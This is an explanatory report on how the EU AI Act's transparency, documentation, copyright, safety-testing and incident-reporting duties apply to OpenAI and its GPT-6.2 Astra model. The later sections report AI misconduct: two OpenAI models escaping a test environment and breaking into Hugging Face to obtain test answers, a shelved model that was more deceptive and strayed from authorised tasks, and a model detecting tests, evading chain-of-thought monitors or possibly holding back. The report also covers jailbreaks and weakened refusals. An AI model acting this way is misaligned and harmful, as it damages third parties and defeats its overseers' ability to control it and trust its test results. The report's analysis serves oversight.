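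ChatGPT was on the market before August 2026, so OpenAI had until 2 December 2026 to mark its output as AI-generated. The duty covers text, images, audio and video. Essays and summaries must be marked, but spelling corrections, translations and computer code are exempt. OpenAI therefore has to either treat outputs from the same conversation differently or mark more than the law requires, which risks flagging a student's own essay as AI-generated because ChatGPT corrected the punctuation.

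The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) was drafted by six independent experts. It generally requires images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs to carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is yet good enough. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, needs no mark.

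Signed metadata is a record attached to the file. Under the open standard C2PA, the software that makes an image records that AI generated it and computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the image. The software then signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The code does not name C2PA, but the media standards body IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that fits the description. The record is difficult to forge but easy to remove, since a screenshot copies the picture without the metadata.

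A watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID watermarks text by influencing which words the model chooses. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally draws one at random. SynthID draws several candidates and picks one through a knockout contest, with scores computed from a secret key and the preceding words. No single word looks odd, but over a long passage a detector with the key can measure that the chosen words score higher than chance would explain. Dathathri and colleagues (2024) tested the method on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini and found almost no difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

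A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose the key labels half of all possible tokens "high" at each step, and the watermark raises their share of the text from 50% to 65%.

| Text | Expected high tokens | How often unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 | Less than once in 50,000 texts |
| 200 tokens, half the signal lost to rewording | 115 | About once in 50 texts |
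| 1,000 tokens, half the signal lost to rewording | 575 | Less than once in 500,000 texts |

A teacher who used the middle row's score as a cut-off for 100 short essays would wrongly suspect roughly two students who wrote their own. Because of such errors, the code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, until the technology improves. The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation or a list of dates.

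### How well the marks survive

Deliberate attacks remove image watermarks quite reliably. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner attacked several watermarking schemes without access to their detectors. After the attacks, detectors found the most resistant watermark in only 43% of images. The winners of a watermark-removal contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference reported in 2025 that they had removed 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible loss of image quality.

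Metadata often fails even when nobody is trying to defeat it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with C2PA metadata, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial. Article 50 does not require platforms that only distribute content to keep or display marks, although the European Commission encourages it.

In 2024, OpenAI said it had developed a text watermark but had not released it. OpenAI said the watermark withstood local paraphrasing but was less robust against translation or rewording by another model, which takes a user only a few seconds.

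The code requires marks to withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and malicious removal, but only as far as technically feasible. It requires "low error rates" but sets no figure, and until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks by their own methods. OpenAI could therefore comply with a watermark that an expert can remove. Most people probably don't try to hide the origin of their content, and such a watermark would still identify it as AI-generated, but a file without a mark may also be AI-generated.

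Checking a file is also cumbersome if each company has its own detector. OpenAI must offer a free detector, and signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their watermark detectors. They could use a shared service, a common way of sending queries, or a readable tag in the content that points to the right detector.

Marks can also create a privacy problem. WITNESS (2026), which works on video and human rights, objected that the code's second draft had no privacy safeguard for signed metadata, the draft's main route to compliance. It argued that data protection law was not enough, because what counts as personal data in such a record is disputed. Under the final code, companies that add extra details should leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. This answers much of the objection, since a journalist's source, for example, should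 not end up in a file's history by default.

### Who signed the marking code

Drafting of the code began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code has one section on marking, for providers, and one on labelling, for deployers. An organisation can sign either section, but the Commission does not let it pick individual commitments.

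By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, according to the European Commission (2026). Of the 266 signatories, 56 had signed both. OpenAI signed only the section on marking, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Meta, although Meta had refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had signed neither section. The signatories of the labelling section include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites.

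OpenAI's choice makes sense for ChatGPT, because customers make most of the deepfakes and publish most of the text. If OpenAI itself published an advertisement containing a deepfake, it would have to label the deepfake and show by other means that the label was adequate. A company that has not signed the code has to do this for all its measures. The European Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with the code point by point, and warns that authorities will probably ask them for more information.

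### Whether labels change what people believe

The code offers deployers a free EU icon with the letters "AI". In user tests in several member states, versions with a word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice than those without one. The experts therefore added separate icons for generated and modified content.

People who notice an AI label may still be influenced by the content. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies and told some of them that an AI was the author. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the label did not significantly change how much the arguments persuaded them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) similarly found that fake videos of people confessing to wrongdoing still influenced many viewers who had been warned that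 the video was a deepfake, even if they believed the warning.

Bontcheva and colleagues partly answer this by describing the label as information about origin, not trustworthiness. An accurate argument is still accurate if ChatGPT wrote it, so readers can reasonably be persuaded by it. This defence works for the policy arguments but not for the fake confessions, because their origin shows that the event never happened. For harmful deepfakes, a label is a poor substitute for removing the video.

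### Documentation for customers and regulators

Many companies build products on OpenAI's models without knowing how OpenAI trained them. Annex XII of the AI Act lists what OpenAI must tell these customers, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, the formats and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. A company that builds a tool to rank job applicants needs this information to write the instructions it must give employers.

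The AI Office and national authorities can request a longer file, described in Annex XI. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices, how OpenAI obtained and filtered the data, and the computation and energy used in training. For the most capable models, it also includes safety documents.

OpenAI has signed the General-Purpose AI Code, whose transparency chapter combines the two annexes in a Model Documentation Form. The form marks each entry for the AI Office, national authorities or customers, so OpenAI can keep one document and give each recipient only the relevant parts. Signatories keep each version of the form for ten years after the model's release and normally answer customers' requests for further information within 14 days.

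None of this has to be public. An ordinary ChatGPT user has no right to see the form, and even a business customer cannot demand OpenAI's trade secrets.

### The public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) requires OpenAI to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, following a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. This duty already applies to every general-purpose model OpenAI has released since 2 August 2025, including GPT-5.

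The template requires the developer to give the amount of training data in broad ranges, with a single range for everything above 10 trillion tokens of text. The developer must name large public datasets and state whether it licensed material from rights holders and whether it used its customers' data or the output of other AI models. It must also describe its crawlers and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content the crawlers took from them.

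The summary for Apertus, an open model that Swiss universities released in September 2025, is especially useful because its developers also published the scripts for rebuilding the training data. Readers can trace the named datasets and search them for a particular website. OpenAI does not release its training data, so readers of an OpenAI summary cannot check the entries against the data.

A developer that collected text from 5 million domains would list 500,000 of them. A large newspaper could probably find its domain on the list, but could not tell which articles the developer took or how often it used them in training. A small photography site might be among the 4.5 million unlisted domains. A novelist could not look up a book, because the template does not require developers to list individual works.

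In July 2025 a broad coalition of European creative industry associations complained that the template and the General-Purpose AI Code failed to give rights holders meaningful protection. Their criticism is strongest for individual authors, who need to know whether specific works were used for training before they can claim payment or sue. The German music rights society GEMA won a case against OpenAI in Munich in November 2025 with evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs. That method works only for texts the model has memorised closely enough to repeat.

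Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's dataset in 2023, citing competition and safety. As a compromise, Recital 107 calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. The template largely lets developers keep secret what competitors would value most, such as how they filtered their data and how much weight they gave each source. A list of large websites reveals much less, since any competitor with a crawler can find them.

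The trade secret argument is therefore weak against the present template, but stronger against a full list of works, which would be enormous and would reveal more of the developer's selection. A confidential search service, which the Act does not require, could help both sides by letting an author enter a title or web address and learn whether it was in the training data, without seeing the rest.

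### The copyright policy

The 2019 Copyright Directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. OpenAI's copyright policy must respect these opt-outs, which should be machine-readable for material online.

The copyright chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code requires signatories to obey robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may collect from a website. Signatories must not bypass paywalls, and must keep their crawlers off sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent large-scale infringers. They also commit to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works and to provide a contact point for complaints.

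The policy helps most with future crawling. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawler today cannot remove its articles from a model OpenAI has already trained, and robots.txt doesn't cover copies on other people's websites. The developers of Apertus went further by applying recent opt-outs to text collected in earlier years, which shows that a developer can respect later objections when it trains a new model. Neither the Act nor the code clearly requires this.

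## Safety testing of the most capable models: GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model, on 17 November 2026. The company has not said how much computation it used for training, but a model this advanced almost certainly counts as posing systemic risk. Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives providers of such models four duties:

- (a) Evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the provider must document it.
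- (b) Assess and reduce the systemic risks that developing, releasing or using the model could create in the EU.
- (c) Report serious incidents without undue delay.
- (d) Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks.

The article does not name any tests, define an acceptable level of risk or require anyone outside the company to check the results. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies these details in the ten commitments of its safety and security chapter.

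### Who signed the Code

More than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, had signed the Code by August 2025, when the duties for models began. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the Code's copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

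Kaplan had a point about some of the measures. Article 55 does not mention a report to the AI Office before release, for example, and recital 114 calls for outside testing only "as appropriate". But a company that rejects the Code, as Meta did, must still meet all four duties and, under Article 55(2), show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. As with the marking code, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their own measures with the Code, and warns them to expect more requests for information.

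### The safety framework

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which covers all its models with systemic risk. The framework sets out when the company will run tests during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it needs at each level of risk. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached.

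The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the release and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The company must review the framework at least once a year and record every change and the reason for it.

The framework also assigns responsibility for risk within the company. The Code suggests giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products, and who would therefore have less to lose from delaying a release.

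OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework long before the EU required anything similar. The Code requires more than the framework in some respects, but OpenAI has also proposed stricter rules for training than the Code's. The Code requires a full risk assessment before release and only lighter tests, such as automated ones, at set points during development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, though no EU rule requires this.

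### The four mandatory risks

Signatories must look for any systemic risk their model could create, including major accidents, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. They must assess four risks whatever that search finds. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's public ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra from the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. These ratings cover only some of the risks that signatories must consider.

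| Risk in the Code | What it covers | OpenAI's public rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more harmful | High for biology and chemistry |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure | Critical |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | High for AI self-improvement, which is one part of this risk |
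| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | None |

"High" and "Critical" are OpenAI's terms, and the AI Act attaches no consequences to them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates the model in three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The card covers more of the loss-of-control risk in separate alignment tests, which check whether the model does what its developer and users intend.

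Harmful manipulation is the clearest gap. The Code requires measurable risk levels for all four risks, so OpenAI should also have set them for manipulation and for nuclear and radiological weapons. It may have done so in the framework it gave the AI Office, but the public cannot tell from the card's ratings.

### Quality standards for the tests

For each risk, a signatory must run model evaluations that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples include question sets and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed list of questions cannot reveal abilities that nobody thought to ask about.

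Each evaluation must meet three scientific standards: it must accurately measure what it sets out to measure, its results must be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a biology test that shows how hard it is to meet all three. OpenAI asked the model to predict whether experiments would support particular hypotheses, and checked its predictions against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model cannot have seen the answers in training, which makes the test more accurate. But 21 results are a small sample, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without the private data. OpenAI presents the test as exploratory, so it probably had little effect on the rating.

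Testers must also draw out the model's full ability. The Code requires them to match the skill and tools of the people who might misuse the model, and to have access, as appropriate, to a version with as few safeguards as possible. A test of the public version might show only that the model refuses to help and miss what an attacker could do after getting around the refusals.

### The UK test of hacking ability

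The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of the two models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. Earlier networks of this kind contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find. The researchers planted none in Zero Energy because they wanted to know whether a model could still discover and exploit a way in, according to the Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

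Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, the week before the launch.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
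|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models had no human help and built or repaired some of their own tools. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the pace of progress surprised the institute. The AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network, had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts as recently as April 2026.

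Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network. If the true success rate were 78%, a perfect result would occur only 5% of the time. The runs are weaker evidence about real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off. That was right for measuring ability, and the Code recommends it, but the result therefore does not show what an ordinary ChatGPT user can do.

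### From estimates to a decision

The signatory next has to work out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, for example by describing the possible paths from a user's request to a serious attack. It also has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, a range or a label such as "moderate".

Such an estimate can change greatly with a small change in how often safeguards work. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer expects 10,000 attempts a year to misuse its model for serious cyberattacks. Its safeguards stop 99.9% of them, and one in ten of the rest causes serious harm. That leaves one seriously harmful attack a year. If attackers find a trick that reduces the share stopped to 99%, there would be ten. To show with 95% confidence that its safeguards stop at least 99.9% of attempts, the developer would need about 3,000 test attempts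 with no failures. Even then, real attackers might use methods that the testers had not tried.

The Code therefore requires a safety margin to cover tests that underestimated the model, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. The company may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable with that margin included.

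To make this decision, the company divides each risk into tiers based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches that tier if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

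OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs in August 2026 that the first Astra model might reach this tier. The UK institute considers its own results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models. Those results fit the second definition better than the first, because Zero Energy was one well-protected network, not a collection of real critical systems. Evidence on real software is more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the earlier Astra model solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges on real systems, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the elite ones.

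The Code allowed OpenAI to release a model rated Critical if it showed that its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and OpenAI evidently concluded that they did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had only two tiers, High and Critical. If Critical is still the top tier, OpenAI needs to add a higher one to comply with the Code because a model has reached it, perhaps for models that can defeat an active security team.

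OpenAI planned to release an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

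The Code lists deception as a possible source of loss of control, and a signatory that finds the risk of losing control unacceptable must not release the model. OpenAI might therefore have reached the same decision under the Code, but it cited its own standards, and nothing public shows that EU law influenced the decision. The Code requires companies to report to the AI Office only on models they place on the market. The Office may never receive a report on a model shelved before release, even though the reasons for shelving it could be more informative than a report on a model that was released.

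### Developers set their own limits

Under the Code, OpenAI defines the tiers, decides how much risk is acceptable and then judges its own model. Critics can fairly object that a company under commercial pressure has a reason to set a generous limit.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what AI companies had already published. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The Code therefore largely builds on what the industry had already promised, which weakens Meta's claim that it requires too much.

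Those promises were often vague, however. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all failed to state in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate, or to name the abilities at which it would pause development. The study graded published documents, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

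The Code improves on this in some ways. A signatory must justify its limits to the AI Office, and if it relaxes them after a bad test result, it must record and explain the change. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Code contains no such exception, so OpenAI would still have to show that the risk from its own model was acceptable.

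The AI Office could set a maximum for the harm society will tolerate and leave companies to choose the tests. The Code does not do this, and its requirement for "appropriate" criteria gives the Office little to enforce. The best argument for leaving the tiers to developers is that fixed ones would soon be out of date. The UK institute expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, but the first Astra models it tested solved it. This argument applies to measures of ability, which change quickly, but it is weaker against a limit on harm because society's tolerance for harm changes slowly.

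### Safeguards against misuse

The Code requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's refusals. It suggests methods but does not prescribe any. A company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, or limit access to users it has vetted. The company must test how well the safeguards work, and the tests should be more thorough when the decision to release the model relies more heavily on them.

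OpenAI said publicly that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. It also disclosed that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and that it had therefore changed which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly solved. For a model rated Critical, weaker resistance to jailbreaks matters more than a small improvement in hacking ability, because the case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards.

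After release, a signatory must keep monitoring how people use the model and whether its safeguards still work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The Code also applies to internal use but leaves the choice of controls to the company.

### Protecting the model's weights

Anyone who stole GPT-6.2 Astra's weights could run the model without OpenAI's filters and train away its refusals. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate protection but does not specify which attackers it must cover. Under the Code, a company must name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups with roughly the capability of ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and good infrastructure for attacks, but no prior access to the company.

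The Code requires the company to keep a register of every stored copy of the weights, encrypt the copies, limit how many people can access them, and check at least every six months who has access. The company must also run models in isolated environments, because insider threats include the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights. The company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

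This minimum is modest for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, because a foreign intelligence service could spend far more than €1 million. The Code does not name states among the attackers every company must plan for. But it also requires protection against "other expected threat actors", and a company whose model can break into well-protected networks should expect states to be interested. OpenAI has not made public whether its security goal includes them. Secrecy is more reasonable for security measures than for test results, because a detailed description would help thieves.

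The Code does not require this protection for a model that is less capable than at least one openly downloadable model, since a thief could download the better model for free. The duty in the Act itself has no such exception.

### The Model Report

OpenAI must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report describes the model and its intended behaviour, gives all relevant test results and explains in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The company includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the Office can judge the tests for itself.

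The company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report or reply to it. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the company promptly sends its reasons for going ahead. For a release on 17 November, the deadline would be 8 December, so millions of people could be using the model for three weeks before the Office saw the complete test results.

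The company must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's reasoning, such as a new ability, a serious incident or a better test. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an update for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

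The Model Report for GPT-6.2 Astra is not public. The Code requires a company to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. OpenAI's system card is far more detailed than a short summary, but OpenAI was already publishing system cards before the AI Act's duties for models began, and how much detail it publishes remains largely its own choice.

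Some confidentiality is justified. A full account of which attacks got past the safeguards would show people how to misuse the model, and companies would probably write less candidly if competitors could read everything. But confidentiality prevents independent researchers from checking whether the safety margin was reasonable or whether the card left out an unfavourable result. The reasons for accepting a risk seldom contain dangerous details, so a public version could state the risk limits and the size of the margin without revealing how to exploit the model.

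### Outside evaluators

The Code requires a company to have both its own staff and qualified outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk. The outside evaluators must be independent of the company, including financially, and need the same access and resources as an internal team. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what such an evaluation can achieve. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, which gave it 15 business days. It had the updated versions for only the last six. The testing period was shorter than the Code's figure, but this does not prove a breach, because that figure is an example and SecureBio used several tests it had already developed. The shorter period still left little time to investigate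 anything unexpected.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, excluding questions it refused to answer, compared with 21.6% for human experts. Its score was about three percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which did better on two other biology tests. SecureBio concluded that the new model was still highly capable but showed no clear jump in ability.

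Its more important finding was a weakness in the safeguards. OpenAI uses separate filters to block dangerous biology requests and also trains the model itself to refuse them. SecureBio switched off the filters and asked for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. With the filters on, every version refused all of these requests, so the public would not have been directly exposed to the weakness. But if an attacker had got past the filters, the first version would have refused almost none of them.

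OpenAI had run its own biology tests, but an outside group still found a gap, which OpenAI closed before release. This is stronger evidence for outside evaluation than a general argument about conflicts of interest.

A company may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must not score higher on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and its safeguards must not be materially weaker.

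OpenAI could have tried to use this exception for biology, because the scores had hardly changed since GPT-6 Astra. The weaker refusals would have defeated that argument, but OpenAI might not have known about them without SecureBio. The exception works badly when the important change is in a safeguard that the usual tests do not measure. The exception would have been hard to defend for hacking, because GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the same network in about a third of the time its predecessor took.

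The Code didn't require OpenAI to choose SecureBio or the UK institute, which has no role under the AI Act. OpenAI also went further than the Code requires by inviting outsiders to work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors of OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI announced the arrangement the day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the assessments will probably matter more for later models.

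Researchers who test a model after its release have firmer rights under the Code. A company that signs the Code must give enough independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It may not normally block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against them for tests that follow the rules. The company selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes.

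### When a model recognises a test

All this testing relies on a model behaving in tests as it would in normal use. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

Earlier models had the same problem. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. A model must be able to tell the two apart to adapt its behaviour to a test, but having this ability does not prove that it does so.

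Recognising a test undermines some results more than others. A high score for a dangerous ability is reliable even if the model knew it was being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, could not have broken into Zero Energy twelve times without the ability to do so. A low score is less reliable, because the model might have held back. Mowshowitz raises this concern about the small declines in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores, but does not claim to have evidence that it held back. Alignment tests are the most vulnerable, because a model that recognises one can behave well until it ends.

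The Code requires testers to use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of deception, including deliberate underperformance. They might train a copy of the model to do its best at a task, or make the test look more like ordinary work. To predict misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried the second approach by simulating its own employees' use of coding agents. Such methods help, but no test can show that a model will behave well in every situation. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

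A signatory that follows the Code should therefore give less weight to good alignment results as its models get better at recognising tests, and increase the safety margin accordingly. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Since it also showed more awareness of being tested, its scores are somewhat weaker evidence of safety than similar scores were in September.

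## Reporting serious incidents with the most capable models: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the intrusion, but experts disagree about whether it had to.

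### The intrusion and its disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws without help. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explains that it had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to measure the models' full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the test answers and broke into its systems to get them.

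One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital SME, an association of small technology companies, describes it as a released product available in Europe. The other model was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

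OpenAI itself had been slow to connect its models to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face said it learned of OpenAI's role only in the week of OpenAI's announcement, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

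### What the EU knew

Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead authors in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had just disclosed similar incidents, had both informed the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo, 2026, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters).

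Both accounts could be true, because the Commission may have known a little earlier than Parliament, whose members have no right under Article 55 to see the reports. "Before they became public" must refer to OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, because Hugging Face had already made the attack itself public five days earlier.

An early phone call or email may not count as a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI did report the intrusion to the AI Office, but neither has published the report or the date it arrived.

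### The deadlines in the Code

The duty to report has applied since August 2025, so it was in force during the intrusion. The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets four deadlines for a first report, each counted from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The table applies these deadlines to two possible starting dates: 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack, and 21 July, the latest date on which OpenAI could have learned that its models were responsible.

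| Type of incident | Limit | If aware on 16 July | If aware on 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 18 July | 23 July |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 21 July | 26 July |
| Death | 10 days | 26 July | 31 July |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 31 July | 5 August |

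The intrusion was a cybersecurity breach, so the five-day limit applied. If the Commission's officials are right that OpenAI informed them by 21 July, and if this first contact contained the required information, OpenAI met the deadline on either date.

However, OpenAI may have become aware earlier. It asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials because its investigation had found that its models had them. Under the Code, the reporting period begins when a company knows of its model's involvement, and a company that finds its models have another firm's credentials has good reason to suspect a breach. If this was when OpenAI became aware, it would have had five days from that finding to report the incident. The date of the finding is not widely known.

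### What the report must contain

In its first report, the company must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The company must also state what it has done or plans to do in response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. For the intrusion, OpenAI could have named Hugging Face as the victim, described the failed test environment, and listed measures such as restricting access to the prototype and alerting the maker of the flawed software.

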